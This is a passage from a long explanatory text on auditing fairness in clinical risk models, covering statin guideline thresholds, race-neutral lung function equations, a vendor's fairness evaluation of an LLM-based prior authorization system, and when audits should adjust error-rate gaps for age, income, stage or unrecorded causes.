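| Recalibrated by group | 7.6% | 20.0% | 3.8 points |
| Equalized odds | 4.2% | 43.6% | 3.9 points |

The penalty narrowed the spread of false positive rates at the 7.5% threshold from 9.4 to 5.4 percentage points. But a doctor who followed the guideline with this model would offer statins to people at about 4% risk and wait until about 44% before routinely considering high-intensity treatment. A check of ranking alone would have missed this problem, because the AUROC hardly changed (0.827 without the constraint, 0.822 with it).

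The guideline fixes the threshold, so without better predictors the only way to change a group's error rates is to change its scores. Training has to raise scores in a low-risk group to find more cases, and lower them in a high-risk group to reduce false alarms. Suppose women with a real risk of 5% and men with a real risk of 10% both score 7.5%. If statins prevent 30% of events, doctors would have to treat 67 of those women to prevent one event, but only 33 of those men. They would also leave men at 9% risk untreated while treating women at 6%.

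However, most of the equalized model's error at 20% was common to all four groups. Its scores were about 24 points too low overall, while the groups differed by about 4 points. Recalibrating all the groups together might correct much of the shared error, but it would also move people across the thresholds, which could make the groups' error rates unequal again.

Recalibration by group also had mixed results. It worked well at the 7.5% threshold, but at 20% it turned a 3.3-point overestimate for Black men into a 7.1-point underestimate, with a confidence interval that just included zero. This was probably because a tenth of the cohort, split into four groups, contained too few high-risk people. Recalibration also widened the spread of false negative rates across groups at 7.5% from 2.0 to 3.8 points, so an audit of error rates would have rated the better-calibrated predictions as less fair.

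Pfohl, Coulet and colleagues (2019) had already shown some of the drawbacks in an earlier attempt, *Creating Fair Models of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease*. Using the records of 250,509 Stanford patients, they trained a model alongside a second network that predicted each patient's race from the model's score and the true outcome, and penalised the model whenever the second network was right. Variation in false negative rates between racial groups fell by more than 80%, but variation in false positive rates rose by a quarter. AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.742 overall and from 0.785 to 0.740 in Black patients. The guideline's 7.5% threshold is for ten-year risk, but the study applied it to patients followed for an average of only 2.9 years. A 7.5% risk over three years implies a much higher risk over ten, so these error rates do not describe decisions under the guideline.

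Audits still compare error rates at fixed thresholds. Kartoun, Khurshid and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction performance and fairness heterogeneity in cardiovascular risk models*, used a threshold of 7.5% for the Pooled Cohort Equations and 5% for CHARGE-AF, a score that predicts atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat). In their largest dataset, CHARGE-AF had a sensitivity 31 points lower in women aged 65 to 74 than in men of that age, and a specificity 33 points higher. They describe this as behaviour indicating unfairness, but lower risks in women could explain it. The calibration slope they used can't show which explanation is right, because it measures whether predictions are too spread out or too bunched together. A score that predicted twice everybody's true hazard of atrial fibrillation could still have a perfect slope.

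### The thresholds now in force

The American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* replaced the 2018 guideline in March 2026. Doctors now use the PREVENT equations from the cross-group ranking example, which do not include race. Khan and Eaton summarise the new guideline in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*.

| Category | Old ten-year risk | New ten-year risk | New advice on statins |
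|---|---|---|---|
| Low | under 5% | under 3% | Reasonable at ages 30–59 if LDL cholesterol is 160–189 mg/dL or 30-year risk is at least 10% |
| Borderline | 5% to 7.5% | 3% to 5% | Reasonable after discussion |
| Intermediate | 7.5% to 20% | 5% to 10% | Recommended |
| High | 20% or more | 10% or more | Recommended at high intensity |

According to Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026), the new equations give risk estimates 40% to 50% lower than the old ones, and in trials the benefits of statins exceeded the harms at risks of about 3% or higher.

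The new thresholds are much less strict than they look, because the old equations overestimated risk. *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* (Saldivar Murphy, Hershey and colleagues, 2026) applied both sets of rules to 6,098 people followed for a median of ten years. Observed events were only 50% to 64% of the number the old equations predicted, depending on the risk category, so an old score of 7.5% meant a real risk of roughly 4% to 5%, close to the new threshold. PREVENT was much better calibrated, with observed events at 81% to 115% of the number predicted.

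The published counts also show how a guideline change alters error rates. The old rule recommended statins to 313 of the 366 people who later had an event, a sensitivity of 86%, and to 53% of those who did not. The new rule recommended them to 300 of the 366 (82%) and to 48% of the others. Of the 506 people who lost their recommendation, 4.9% had an event. The study plays down this number, but it is well above the 3% at which trials found a net benefit. Most of these people moved into the borderline category, where a statin is still reasonable, so whether they take one depends largely on what their doctors advise.

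*Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines* (Diao, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the new PREVENT equations from that of the new threshold. The study used survey data on 24,199 adults and counted people who already took a statin or qualified for one. Switching to PREVENT while keeping the 7.5% threshold would remove 10.4 million Americans from that count. Lowering the threshold to 5% would bring back 7.4 million, for a net loss of 3.0 million.

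The share of Black adults taking or qualifying for a statin fell by 4.3 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points among White adults. It fell by 4.0 points in men and rose by 0.6 points in women. If adults for whom a statin is only considered reasonable are also counted, the total rises by 20.8 million, but the share rises by 6.2 points among Black adults and 12.5 points among White adults. *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines* (Spitz, Metlock and colleagues, 2026) also found a large rise under the wider criteria, from 39.8% of adults to 54.3%.

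Diao and colleagues attribute the racial difference to removing race from the equations, since the old equations predicted higher risks for Black adults. Whether the change harms Black patients depends on how accurate those higher predictions were. Black adults already receive fewer statins than guidelines recommend and die of cardiovascular disease more often, so Diao and colleagues warn that the treatment gap may widen.

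Age limits can have an even larger effect. The old guideline made no risk-based recommendation after age 75. Among people aged 76 to 79, the share taking or qualifying for a statin rises by 34.6 percentage points under the new rules. A tool that followed the old guideline would have missed many high-risk people aged 76 and over, however good its predictions were.

### When the definition of disease includes race

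Guidelines for lung disease changed what counts as abnormal. Spirometry measures how much air a person can blow out, in total and in the first second. Tall people have larger lungs, so doctors compare the result with the value expected in healthy people of the same age, sex and height. They conventionally call a result abnormal if it falls below the 5th percentile for that group.

For decades, many laboratories also adjusted the expected value for race. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) traces one common adjustment to a 1974 study of asbestos workers, which proposed a factor of 1.132. With this factor, lung volumes about 12% lower are considered normal in Black people. In 2012, the Global Lung Function Initiative published more detailed equations with separate expected values for White, Black, Northeast Asian and Southeast Asian people,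 and an average for everyone else.

If the lower limit for a White patient is 2.80 litres, the 1974 factor sets it at 2.47 litres for a Black patient of the same age, sex and height. A measurement of 2.60 litres is then abnormal in the White patient and normal in the Black patient.

The same organisation published race-neutral equations in 2022, weighting the data so that each of the four groups counts equally. American and European lung societies now recommend them for everyone. Adibi and Sadatsafavi calculate that for Black adults the new equations move the expected volume in the first second about 62% of the way towards the White value. In the example, this would set the limit at about 2.68 litres for both patients. A Black patient's result of 2.60 litres would change from normal to abnormal, and a White patient's result of 2.75 litres would change from abnormal to normal.

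*Global, race-neutral reference equations and pulmonary function test interpretation* (2023) applied race-specific and race-neutral equations to the tests of 2,722 Black and 5,709 White patients at one academic hospital. Switching to the race-neutral equations raised the share with restriction, a pattern that suggests small or stiff lungs, from 26.8% to 37.5% in Black patients (about 290 more people) and lowered it from 22.6% to 18.0% in White patients (about 260 fewer). The racial gap in restriction widened from 4 to nearly 20 percentage points. The share with obstruction, or narrowed airways, did not change significantly in either group, because obstruction is diagnosed from the ratio of two lung volumes. Across the United States, the switch may change the classification of about 12.5 million people.

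Lung societies justified the switch to a race-neutral score partly with evidence that the same lung volume carries the same risk of death in Black and White people. The new score therefore comes closer to sufficiency, meaning equal calibration across groups. The old score met the independence criterion instead, because its distribution was the same in each group. Independence can matter when employers use the test. A 1978 American rule on cotton dust required a race adjustment to stop employers from rejecting Black applicants over their test results.

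The new equations also rest on the unstated assumption that 62% of the Black–White difference came from harmful surroundings and other social causes, because they move the expected value 62% of the way. Adibi and Sadatsafavi cite an estimate of 26% from their own earlier study. If that is right, the new equations label some healthy Black patients as ill. But the estimate can include only the exposures that the study measured, so 26% may be too low.

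Testing which equations better predict patients' outcomes does not resolve this. Among people with lung disease or at risk of it, the race-specific score predicted death within ten years with an AUROC of 0.604, and the race-neutral score with 0.640. A deliberately unrealistic score, which used the same expected lung volume for everybody, reached 0.787. Lung volume falls with age and older people are more likely to die within ten years, so this score did well because it did not adjust for age.

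### Rescoring the same predictions

Changing a diagnostic definition can create a gap in error rates even when the model stays the same. In this example, a model predicts restriction from chest X-rays in 1,000 Black and 1,000 White patients. The numbers of patients with restriction match the rates in the hospital study, but the model's results are invented. The example also assumes that each group's labels change in only one direction.

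| | Black patients, old definition | Black patients, new definition | White patients, old definition | White patients, new definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With restriction | 268 | 375 | 226 | 180 |
| With restriction and flagged | 230 | 250 | 194 | 162 |
| Sensitivity | 86% | 67% | 86% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 3% | 5% | 9% |

The model flags the same 270 Black patients and 236 White patients throughout. Yet the gap in sensitivity grows from zero to 23 percentage points, because the model flags only 20 of the 107 Black patients who newly count as having restriction.

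If the hospital then retrains the model on the new labels, an auditor should score both models under both definitions. Suppose the results for Black patients are as follows.

| Sensitivity in Black patients | Old definition | New definition |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 86% | 67% |
| Retrained model | 92% | 85% |

The new definition lowered the old model's sensitivity by 19 points from 86%, and retraining then raised it by 18 points to 85%. A before-and-after comparison would show only the one-point fall. Under the old definition, the same retraining would have raised sensitivity by only 6 points. The split between label change and model change therefore depends on the order of the steps, which is a good reason to publish each model's sensitivity under both definitions. For statins, Diao and colleagues also made the changes in sequence, first the equations and then the threshold.

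Rescoring requires the original measurements. A dataset that spans the 2022 change and records only whether restriction was present mixes two definitions, and a model trained on it will learn a blend of both. Even with those measurements, rescoring cannot show which definition is right.

### When a guideline decides who gets scanned

Some guidelines determine which patients get scanned. A coronary calcium scan shows hardened deposits in the heart's arteries and helps doctors decide about statins. According to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Updated Guidelines on the Management of Dyslipidemia*, doctors following the 2018 guideline used these scans for that purpose only in people at borderline or intermediate risk. The 2026 guideline still focuses on those categories but defines them with different equations and thresholds. A hospital's collection of scans will therefore contain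 few people whom the equations place at low risk.

Some people with low predicted risk have serious disease. In the cohort that Saldivar Murphy and colleagues studied, everyone had a scan regardless of predicted risk. Among low-risk people, 7.0% of those with a calcium score of at least 100 had a heart attack or stroke within ten years, compared with 0.9% of those with no calcium.

Leaving out people who are ineligible for a scan can hide a gap in sensitivity between groups. Suppose that two groups each include 100 people with calcium deposits, and that 80 of them are eligible for a scan in group A and 50 in group B. In both groups, a model finds 90% of cases among eligible people and 60% among everyone else, perhaps because their deposits are smaller. An audit of hospital scans, which cover only eligible people, would show a sensitivity of 90% in both groups. If everybody had a scan, sensitivity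 would be 84% in group A and 75% in group B.

Restricting scans to patients who meet a guideline's cutoff resembles undertesting, except that the doctors have followed the rule correctly. It is also harder to correct for, because the Begg and Greenes method needs some tested patients of every kind, and no one below the cutoff is tested when the rule is strictly applied. An auditor can then limit claims about the error rate to eligible patients or find a cohort in which everyone was scanned.

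### A vendor's test of its own approval system

American health insurers often require prior authorization, meaning they must approve a treatment or scan before they will pay for it. Anterior sells a system that uses language models to compare a patient's records with the insurer's criteria. The system either recommends approval or passes the case to a human reviewer, and never recommends denial. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, 2026) reports the company's own evaluation of the system.

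They reject equal approval rates as a goal because the criteria and the need for care can legitimately differ by age and sex. For example, if insurers approve most requests for breast scans but few for spinal surgery, women may have a higher approval rate overall even when every decision is correct.

The evaluation measures how often the system disagreed with nurses who reviewed the same documents. An error is either an approval the nurse would not have given or an unnecessary referral to a human. The data covered 7,166 cases under 27 guidelines. Selvaraj and colleagues decided in advance that a difference of up to five percentage points would be too small to matter, and required the whole 95% confidence interval to fall within that margin.

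| Comparison | Cases | Error rates | 95% interval for the difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women vs men | 6,505 | 5.8% vs 6.3% | −1.7 to 0.7 |
| Aged 22–50 vs 51 and over | 6,786 | 5.8% vs 6.3% | −1.7 to 0.7 |
| Non-White vs White | 920 | 6.7% vs 7.3% | −4.8 to 3.7 |
| Lower vs higher socioeconomic status | 1,929 | 5.9% vs 5.7% | −2.6 to 2.8 |

Insurance type stood in for socioeconomic status. The researchers accounted for clinical differences by using a logistic regression with fixed effects for each guideline to compare patients whose requests fell under the same criteria. They also adjusted for one other demographic variable at a time. All the adjusted differences were below 0.6 points, but the intervals for race extended beyond the five-point margin. Selvaraj and colleagues rightly call the result for race inconclusive. The records stated race in only 13% of cases, and the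 analysis combined all non-White patients into one group.

The results for sex and age suggest that there are no large gaps in total errors, but the five-point margin is wide when the error rate is about 6%. With intervals as narrow as those for sex, a group with a 9% error rate would pass, even though its rate is 50% higher.

Combining the two kinds of error could also hide a difference between groups. If one group had 50 wrong approvals and 10 unnecessary referrals per 1,000 cases, and another had 10 wrong approvals and 50 unnecessary referrals, both would have an error rate of 6%, but patients in the second group would face needless delays five times as often. Separate rates for each kind of error would show whether this happens. The nurses also reviewed cases after the system had made its recommendation, and if they could see it, they may have been more inclined to agree.

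### Agreement with a guideline as a standard

Anterior treats the insurer's criteria as the right answer, much as the statin study does with the guideline's thresholds. Supporters can argue that this lets auditors judge the model separately from the policy. An auditor can check whether a model applies a published rule equally well to everyone without deciding what good care is, and people who object to the rule can take that up with the committee that wrote it. A model that departs from the guideline without disclosure also misleads doctors, who assume that its 7.5% means the same as the guideline's.

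A rule based on unrepresentative evidence can still be sound. Women were underrepresented in statin trials, but Diao and colleagues note that statins reduce heart attacks and strokes by similar proportions in women and men, so the committee's assumption of equal proportional benefit seems to have held.

In other cases, the evidence was misleading. The Pooled Cohort Equations came from cohorts of Black and White Americans, most of them White. Pfohl and colleagues cite studies in which the equations overestimated risk in Chinese patients and underestimated it in Korean women. A model that reproduced the equations exactly would repeat both errors while always agreeing with the guideline. Judging a model against a single correct answer is also too narrow when several treatments are acceptable, as with many medical questions people ask language models.

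The choice of rule can involve values as well as evidence. In one survey of 66 American lung specialists that Adibi and Sadatsafavi cite, 64% preferred the race-neutral lung equations and 9% the race-specific ones. In Adibi and Sadatsafavi's own survey of 994 adults in 43 countries, 40% preferred the race-specific equations and 28% the race-neutral ones. Medical societies also disagree, and two kept race in calculators for chest surgery and fracture risk because removing it would have made predictions disproportionately less accurate for underserved groups. In prior authorization, insurers write the criteria and pay for the care they approve, so the criteria could be too strict, and a system that applied them equally to everyone could still pass the audit.

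Agreement with a guideline is a reasonable test of whether a model applies the rule correctly, but testing the rule itself requires data on patients' outcomes. Long follow-up showed that the old equations used to guide statin treatment overestimated risk. Testing prior authorization rules in the same way would mean tracking what happened to patients whose care was delayed or refused.

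## Which differences an audit should adjust for

An auditor can adjust a gap in error rates for anything in the records, such as age, severity of illness or hospital. Adjusting for enough variables may make the gap disappear, even though patients suffer the same errors as before. Choosing the variables requires an assumption about causes and a moral judgement, neither of which can come from the data alone.

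### Prevalence, presentation and annotation

Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, describe three ways patient groups can differ in a medical imaging dataset. A disease may be more common in one group (a prevalence disparity), it may look different on a scan (a presentation disparity), or people with the same condition may get different labels (an annotation disparity). They call a difference fair if a model should use it and unfair if the model should ignore or correct it.

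The formal definitions in the table come from *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024). $A$ is the patient's group, $Z$ the true condition, $X_Z$ the visible signs of disease and $Y$ the label.

| Disparity | What differs between groups | Fair example | Unfair example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | $P(Z \mid A)$ | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Poor access keeps some patients of one race out of skin clinics, which distorts how common skin cancer looks in the clinics' data |
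| Presentation | $P(X_Z \mid Z, A)$ | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because their breast density differs | Doctors in one region refer patients for ultrasound later, so disease looks more advanced there |
| Annotation | $P(Y \mid Z, A)$ | Doctors consider a patient's age when diagnosing osteoporosis from a CT scan | Software that turns radiology reports into labels makes more mistakes in Spanish than in English |

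As a rough test, Jones and colleagues suggest imagining an unbiased setting and asking whether the difference would still exist there. Their checklist also includes whether the difference will persist once the model is in use. This is a much weaker test, because a region may keep referring patients late for years after adopting the model, and that would not make late referral fair. The checklist therefore also covers known biological mechanisms and what a medical ethicist would accept.

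Opinions about a difference can change. For decades, lung societies accepted the annotation disparity built into race-specific lung function equations, but now reject it.

### Why fair and unfair differences can look identical

Suppose a skin clinic has records of 1,000 patients from each of two groups, with 100 cancers in group A and 200 in group B. Suspicious lesions may be cancerous twice as often in group B. Or the true rate may be 10% in both groups, but access to care differs. In that case, group B would have 2,000 people with suspicious lesions, 200 of them with cancer, and 1,000 of the 1,800 with harmless lesions would never reach the clinic.

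If the people who stay away have lesions like those of the people who come, both explanations produce the same images, labels and group sizes. A model trained on the records will learn that a lesion in group B carries a 20% risk. It should learn this under the first explanation, but under the second it will predict twice the true risk as soon as access improves.

In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones and colleagues argue that this problem is general, because opposing causal explanations can always fit the same dataset equally well. Jones and Glocker (2025) restate the argument more briefly in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, concluding that every fairness metric depends on assumptions about causes and about which differences a model should preserve.

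An independent survey of skin lesions in the whole population would show whether group B's true rate is 10% or 20%. If the survey found 20% because people in group B do more outdoor work without sun protection, someone would still have to decide what to do about it. A model should use the higher risk to find cancers, while a health authority might regard it as an injustice to put right.

The size of a gap is also a poor guide to its cause, because the same labelling fault can produce a clear gap in one dataset and none in another. Jones and Glocker took 11 combinations of a medical image dataset and a patient characteristic, such as chest X-rays and sex. In each, they mislabelled a random 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy, trained models on these labels and tested them on correct ones. The loss of accuracy depended on how easily a model could recognise the group from the image.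 Where a separate classifier recognised it with an AUROC below 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly, because what the model had learned from the other group helped it classify the mislabelled one. As groups became easier to recognise, accuracy fell further in the mislabelled group.

An auditor who compares patients with the same recorded severity gets the same adjusted gap in error rates whether severity differs between groups for biological reasons or because one group waited longer for a doctor. To interpret that gap, the auditor has to assume why severity differs. If group membership led to the difference, the auditor also has to judge whether the part of the gap due to severity is a harm the audit should count.

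### Age, income, insurance, stage and hospital

Age is often the easiest case. If one group is older, as White patients were in the Boston emergency records, and a model makes more mistakes in older people, comparing patients of the same age removes the part of the gap in error rates that is due to age.

But age at diagnosis can be a consequence of hardship. If one group develops heart disease ten years early because of poverty, a model that treats youth as a sign of low risk will miss many of those cases, and adjusting for age will remove those misses from the measured gap between groups. Rules based on age can have similar effects. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) cites American research that found mammography screening would have to start ten years earlier in Black patients than in White patients to detect breast cancer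 at similar rates.

Comparing groups at very old ages can also create a false association. In a group with high mortality, people who reach 90 may be unusually healthy, so a model's error rates could differ between the groups' 90-year-olds for reasons that do not apply to the groups as a whole.

Income is usually a mediator, because discrimination in schools and jobs lowers some groups' incomes, and poorer people often get worse care. Chakradeo and colleagues report that SCORE2, a European heart risk score, performs worse in Dutch residents of low socioeconomic status and in those of non-Dutch origin. If poverty explained the gap for people of non-Dutch origin, adjusting for income would remove it from the results, but they would still get worse predictions.

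Adjusting for income could still help developers find out why outcomes differ between groups. An American score from 2007 predicted a lower chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean for African American and Hispanic women. Income, education and insurance probably explained the difference in outcomes, and the developers removed race from the score in 2021. Adjusting for income can also correct an accident of recruitment, such as when a study recruits one group in a rich suburb and the other in a poor district.

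Adjusting for current income can mislead an audit because illness reduces income. In a rich group, many people with low incomes may be poor because they are too ill to work, while in a poor group most have low incomes for other reasons. Comparing people with the same low income would then compare sicker patients from the rich group with healthier patients from the poor group. Adjusting for income from before the illness avoids this problem.

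Adjusting for insurance has a similar weakness, since people qualify for it in different ways. American public insurance covers nearly everyone from the age of 65, many people with low incomes and some younger people with disabilities. Among publicly insured people under 65, those from a richer group may be more likely to have a disability, so the groups could differ in health even if they did not in the whole population. Comparing patients with the same insurance makes sense if insurers only record diagnoses differently, but it hides the harm if patients with poor coverage skip tests that the model needs.

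### When adjustment enlarges or reverses a gap

Adjusting for disease stage at presentation does not always shrink a gap. In this invented example, patients in group B wait longer to see a doctor, so more of their cancers are advanced and easy to detect.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that are advanced | 30% | 80% |
| Sensitivity for advanced cancers | 95% | 90% |
| Sensitivity for early cancers | 50% | 40% |
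| Overall sensitivity | 64% | 80% |

The model is less sensitive for group B at both stages, yet its overall sensitivity is 16 points higher for that group. Adjusting for stage reveals the model's weakness but hides the delay in group B's diagnosis, which the crude gap makes look like an advantage. An audit should therefore also report each group's stage distribution.

Epidemiologists call it overadjustment bias when adjusting for a variable moves an estimate further from the effect they want to measure. *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) shows that adjusting for a mediator can move the estimate in any direction, although many epidemiologists assume it makes a difference look too small. In the paper's simulation, women with more education had a breast cancer risk 2 percentage points higher than other women, and adjusting for smoking raised the difference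 to 13 points. Education lowered the risk by reducing smoking but raised it by more through its other effects, and the adjustment removed only the protective part.

An auditor can often predict how adjusting for a mediator will change a difference between groups. If the path through the mediator works against all the other paths combined, adjusting for it enlarges the difference or reverses its sign. If they work in the same direction, the difference shrinks. This rule may fail for non-collapsible measures such as odds ratios. Whether the result counts as overadjustment depends on what the auditor wants to estimate. Adjusting for stage is a mistake when estimating how the whole system serves group B, but it is necessary when estimating how well the model reads cancers at a given stage.

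Adjusting for stage can also create a gap where none exists. Suppose two groups each have 50 slow-growing and 50 fast-growing cancers, and a model finds 45 of the slow ones and 25 of the fast ones in each group. Sensitivity is 70% in both. In group A, prompt care means every slow cancer is diagnosed early, and only the fast ones are advanced at diagnosis. In group B, delays mean all 100 are advanced. Among advanced cancers, sensitivity is 50% in group A and 70% in group B. Stage is a collider here, because access to care and speed of growth both affect it. Recording speed of growth and adjusting for it too would remove the false gap.

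Adjusting for hospital can erase a harm, as in the two-hospital example. Restricting an audit to one specialist centre can create a false association. *Healthcare utilization is a collider* (Weiskopf, Dorr and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an invented study of gout and rheumatoid arthritis. The two diseases are unrelated among all 10,000 patients (risk ratio 1.0), but the risk ratio is 0.11 among the 1,427 who attend a rheumatology clinic, as if gout protected people from rheumatoid arthritis. This happens because most clinic patients without gout are there for rheumatoid arthritis.

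An audit could go wrong in the same way at a hospital that treats everyone from its own neighbourhood but only severe cases from elsewhere. If the groups live in different places, their severity will differ among the hospital's patients even if it is the same in the wider population. An auditor who knew from outside data how likely each kind of patient was to attend could reweight the sample, so Weiskopf and colleagues' warning that later adjustment cannot repair it is a little too strong. However, hospital records alone rarely contain the information needed for this reweighting.

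### Reporting the crude gap and the adjusted gap

The main argument for reporting the crude gap is that patients bear a model's errors whatever the cause. A woman whose cancer the model misses is no better off because the miss rate is the same for everyone with her type of tumour. Reporting the crude gap also gives a developer less freedom to choose a favourable analysis, since ten optional variables allow 1,024 different adjustments, and one of them may well produce a reassuring result.

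The argument for the adjusted gap is that the remedy depends on the cause. If a model misses more cases in one group because patients in that group arrive without recent blood tests, ordering the tests may help much more than retraining the model. A developer who saw only the crude gap might instead lower the threshold for that group, which would add false alarms without supplying the missing tests.

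| Decision | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|
| Whether to introduce or keep a model | Crude error rates in each group, with and without the model |
| Which patients need an extra check by a doctor | Crude error rates in each group |
| Whether to retrain the model | The gap among patients with similar disease and equally complete records |
| Whether to improve access or testing | How much the gap changes after adjustment for access or testing |

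A hospital deciding whether to introduce a model needs to know more than the crude gap in error rates between groups. Suppose doctors alone find 50% of cases in each of two groups, and with the model they find 80% in one and 65% in the other. The model has created a 15-point gap, but both groups are better off. A hospital could close the gap by making the model worse for the first group, which Jones and Glocker call "levelling down". Publishing each group's error rate as well as the gap makes levelling down easy to spot.

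The crude gap also depends on assumptions. It describes the patients in the audit, so if the hospital tested only some of its patients, the crude gap already includes the effects of that selection. An audit should report both the crude and adjusted gaps and list the variables it adjusted for.

### Causes that nobody recorded

An adjustment can include only what the records contain. A sensitivity analysis (the term has nothing to do with a model's sensitivity) asks how strong an unrecorded cause would have to be to change the conclusion. For a single yes-or-no cause with the same effect in both groups, the arithmetic is simple:

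$$\text{change in the gap} = \text{effect on the miss rate} \times \text{difference in how common the cause is}$$

If the adjusted gap in missed cases is 6 percentage points, a cause that raises the miss rate by 20 points would have to be 30 points more common in one group to explain the whole gap. A doctor may be able to say whether a difference that large is plausible.

Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, developed a more general method for auditing who gets treatment. They compare groups on the share of patients treated among those who would otherwise have a bad outcome, such as death:

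$$P(T=1 \mid Y(0)=1),$$

where $T=1$ means treatment and $Y(0)=1$ means a bad outcome without it. Because $Y(0)$ is unknown for treated patients, Byun and colleagues estimate the risk without treatment from records that predate the treatment, when every patient went without.

Even if doctors used information missing from the records, counting can still bound the treatment rate among patients who would die untreated. Suppose 90 of 100 patients would die untreated, and doctors treat 50. At most 10 of the treated patients would have survived anyway, so at least 40 would have died without treatment. The treatment rate among the 90 is therefore between 44% (40/90) and 56% (50/90).

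The limits are less helpful when fewer people are at risk. If 300 of 1,000 patients would die and doctors treat 300, the share of patients who would die that get treatment could be anything from zero to 100%. Recorded variables can narrow this range. Suppose 250 of the patients are visibly frail. Of these, 225 would die, and doctors treat 200 of the 250. Among the other 750, 75 would die and doctors treat 100. Doctors then treat between 175 and 200 of the frail patients who would die, and between zero and 75 of the others who would die. The overall rate is therefore between 58% and 92%.

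The method assumes that patients with the same recorded characteristics had the same untreated risk before and after the treatment arrived. It also assumes that, within each group, the patients who would have a bad outcome had the same mix of recorded characteristics in both periods.

If these limits are too wide, an auditor can add an assumption about how much doctors' unrecorded information matters:

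$$\frac{1}{\gamma} \le \frac{P(T=1 \mid Y(0)=0, X)}{P(T=1 \mid Y(0)=1, X)} \le \gamma.$$

$X$ stands for the recorded characteristics. With $\gamma = 1$, patients who look alike in the records are equally likely to get treatment whether or not they would die without it. With $\gamma = 1.1$, their chances can differ by a factor of up to 1.1. When deaths are rare, the limits are roughly the recorded treatment rate divided and multiplied by $\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 1.1$ a rate of 20% becomes a range of 18% to 22%.

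Byun and colleagues applied this to Paxlovid, an antiviral drug for COVID-19, using records of eligible outpatients from 76 American centres. With no limit on $\gamma$, the results were uninformative because deaths were rare and treatment was more common than death. Black patients who would have died untreated were less likely to get the drug than similar White patients for any $\gamma$ up to 1.11, and less likely than similar Asian patients for any $\gamma$ up to 1.21.

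To judge whether such values were large, the researchers used diabetes as a benchmark. They predicted each patient's chance of treatment with and without diabetes, and the two predictions never differed by more than a factor of 1.09. They conclude that an unrecorded cause would have to matter more than diabetes to explain the disparities.

The margin for White patients is small. Everyone in the analysis was already eligible for Paxlovid, so diabetes may have had little further influence on who got it. Other factors could matter more, such as time since symptoms began, because patients must start the drug within five days. Several weaker factors could also combine. The result for Asian patients is more robust. By the rough rule for rare deaths, two groups' ranges separate only when their treatment rates differ by a factor of more than $\gamma^2$, which is about 1.23 for White patients and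 1.46 for Asian patients.

The assumption of stable risk is also doubtful, because Paxlovid reached American patients in December 2021, just as the milder Omicron variant was spreading. A uniform fall in the death rate would barely change these results, because the limits hardly depend on the death rate when it is low. A change in who was at risk could matter more. Finding an unrecorded cause would not make a disparity fair. If Black patients got less Paxlovid because they reached a doctor too late, the delay would explain the gap and might be the injustice to correct.

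An auditor does not need these limits to find out whom a model flags, because a flag depends only on the model's inputs. If old records contain all of those inputs, the auditor can run the model on patients from before the treatment existed and count the missed cases. Byun and colleagues' method is more useful for the next step, when doctors decide whom to treat, because they may use information that the records lack.

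### What to decide before seeing the results

Before calculating any gap, an auditor should write a plan that specifies the groups, error rates, threshold and label, the smallest gap that would matter, and the number of cases needed to detect it. The plan should include a causal diagram and give a reason for each adjustment. For every mediator, it should state whether the audit treats the path through it as fair and who made that judgement. It should also list the likely unrecorded causes and say how strong they might be. Later analyses can still be useful if the auditor labels them as exploratory.

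Current reporting standards cover part of this. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out a 27-item checklist for studies that develop or test clinical prediction models. Study authors should describe known health inequalities, report differences between key demographic groups in the data, and give the model's performance in key subgroups with confidence intervals. They should also state whether data preparation and outcome assessment were consistent across groups. If the outcome requires subjective judgement, they should describe the assessors' qualifications and demographic characteristics. They should explain their choice of outcome and any method they used to improve fairness. They must say where readers can find the study protocol, or state that they did not prepare one.

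The STANDING Together recommendations deal more directly with choosing groups. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents 29 of them, 18 for people who document datasets and 11 for people who use them. Users should identify groups at risk of harm in advance, report performance and its uncertainty for each, and then search for problems in other groups. They should treat unequal or uncertain performance as a risk and plan how to manage it. People who document datasets should describe who may be missing and which labels are likely to be biased, including proxies such as cost used to represent need.

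Users should also compare each group with the overall study population, which can mislead for non-collapsible measures such as AUROC.

Neither standard specifically requires authors to publish crude and adjusted gaps side by side, or to explain why they adjusted for one variable and not another. Collins and colleagues note that TRIPOD+AI covers how to report a study, not how to conduct it. An auditor can still put the causal diagram and the reasons for each adjustment in the protocol, so that readers can check them against the published analysis.

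## Balancing the test set in the chest X-ray dispute

In 2021, researchers reported that chest X-ray models labeled sick patients healthy more often in underserved groups, which they called underdiagnosis. Critics replied that the groups differed in age and in how often they had any recorded disease. When some of those critics balanced the test data on both, most of the gap between Black and White patients disappeared. But the balancing relied on recorded diagnoses, so if doctors had overlooked disease in Black patients, it could have hidden evidence of underdiagnosis.

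### The underdiagnosis study

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used 707,626 images from three public collections: MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, CheXpert from Stanford, and ChestX-ray14 from a research hospital run by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. An image counted as "no finding" if the software marked no disease as definitely present, so an image whose report mentioned only possible pneumonia could count too.

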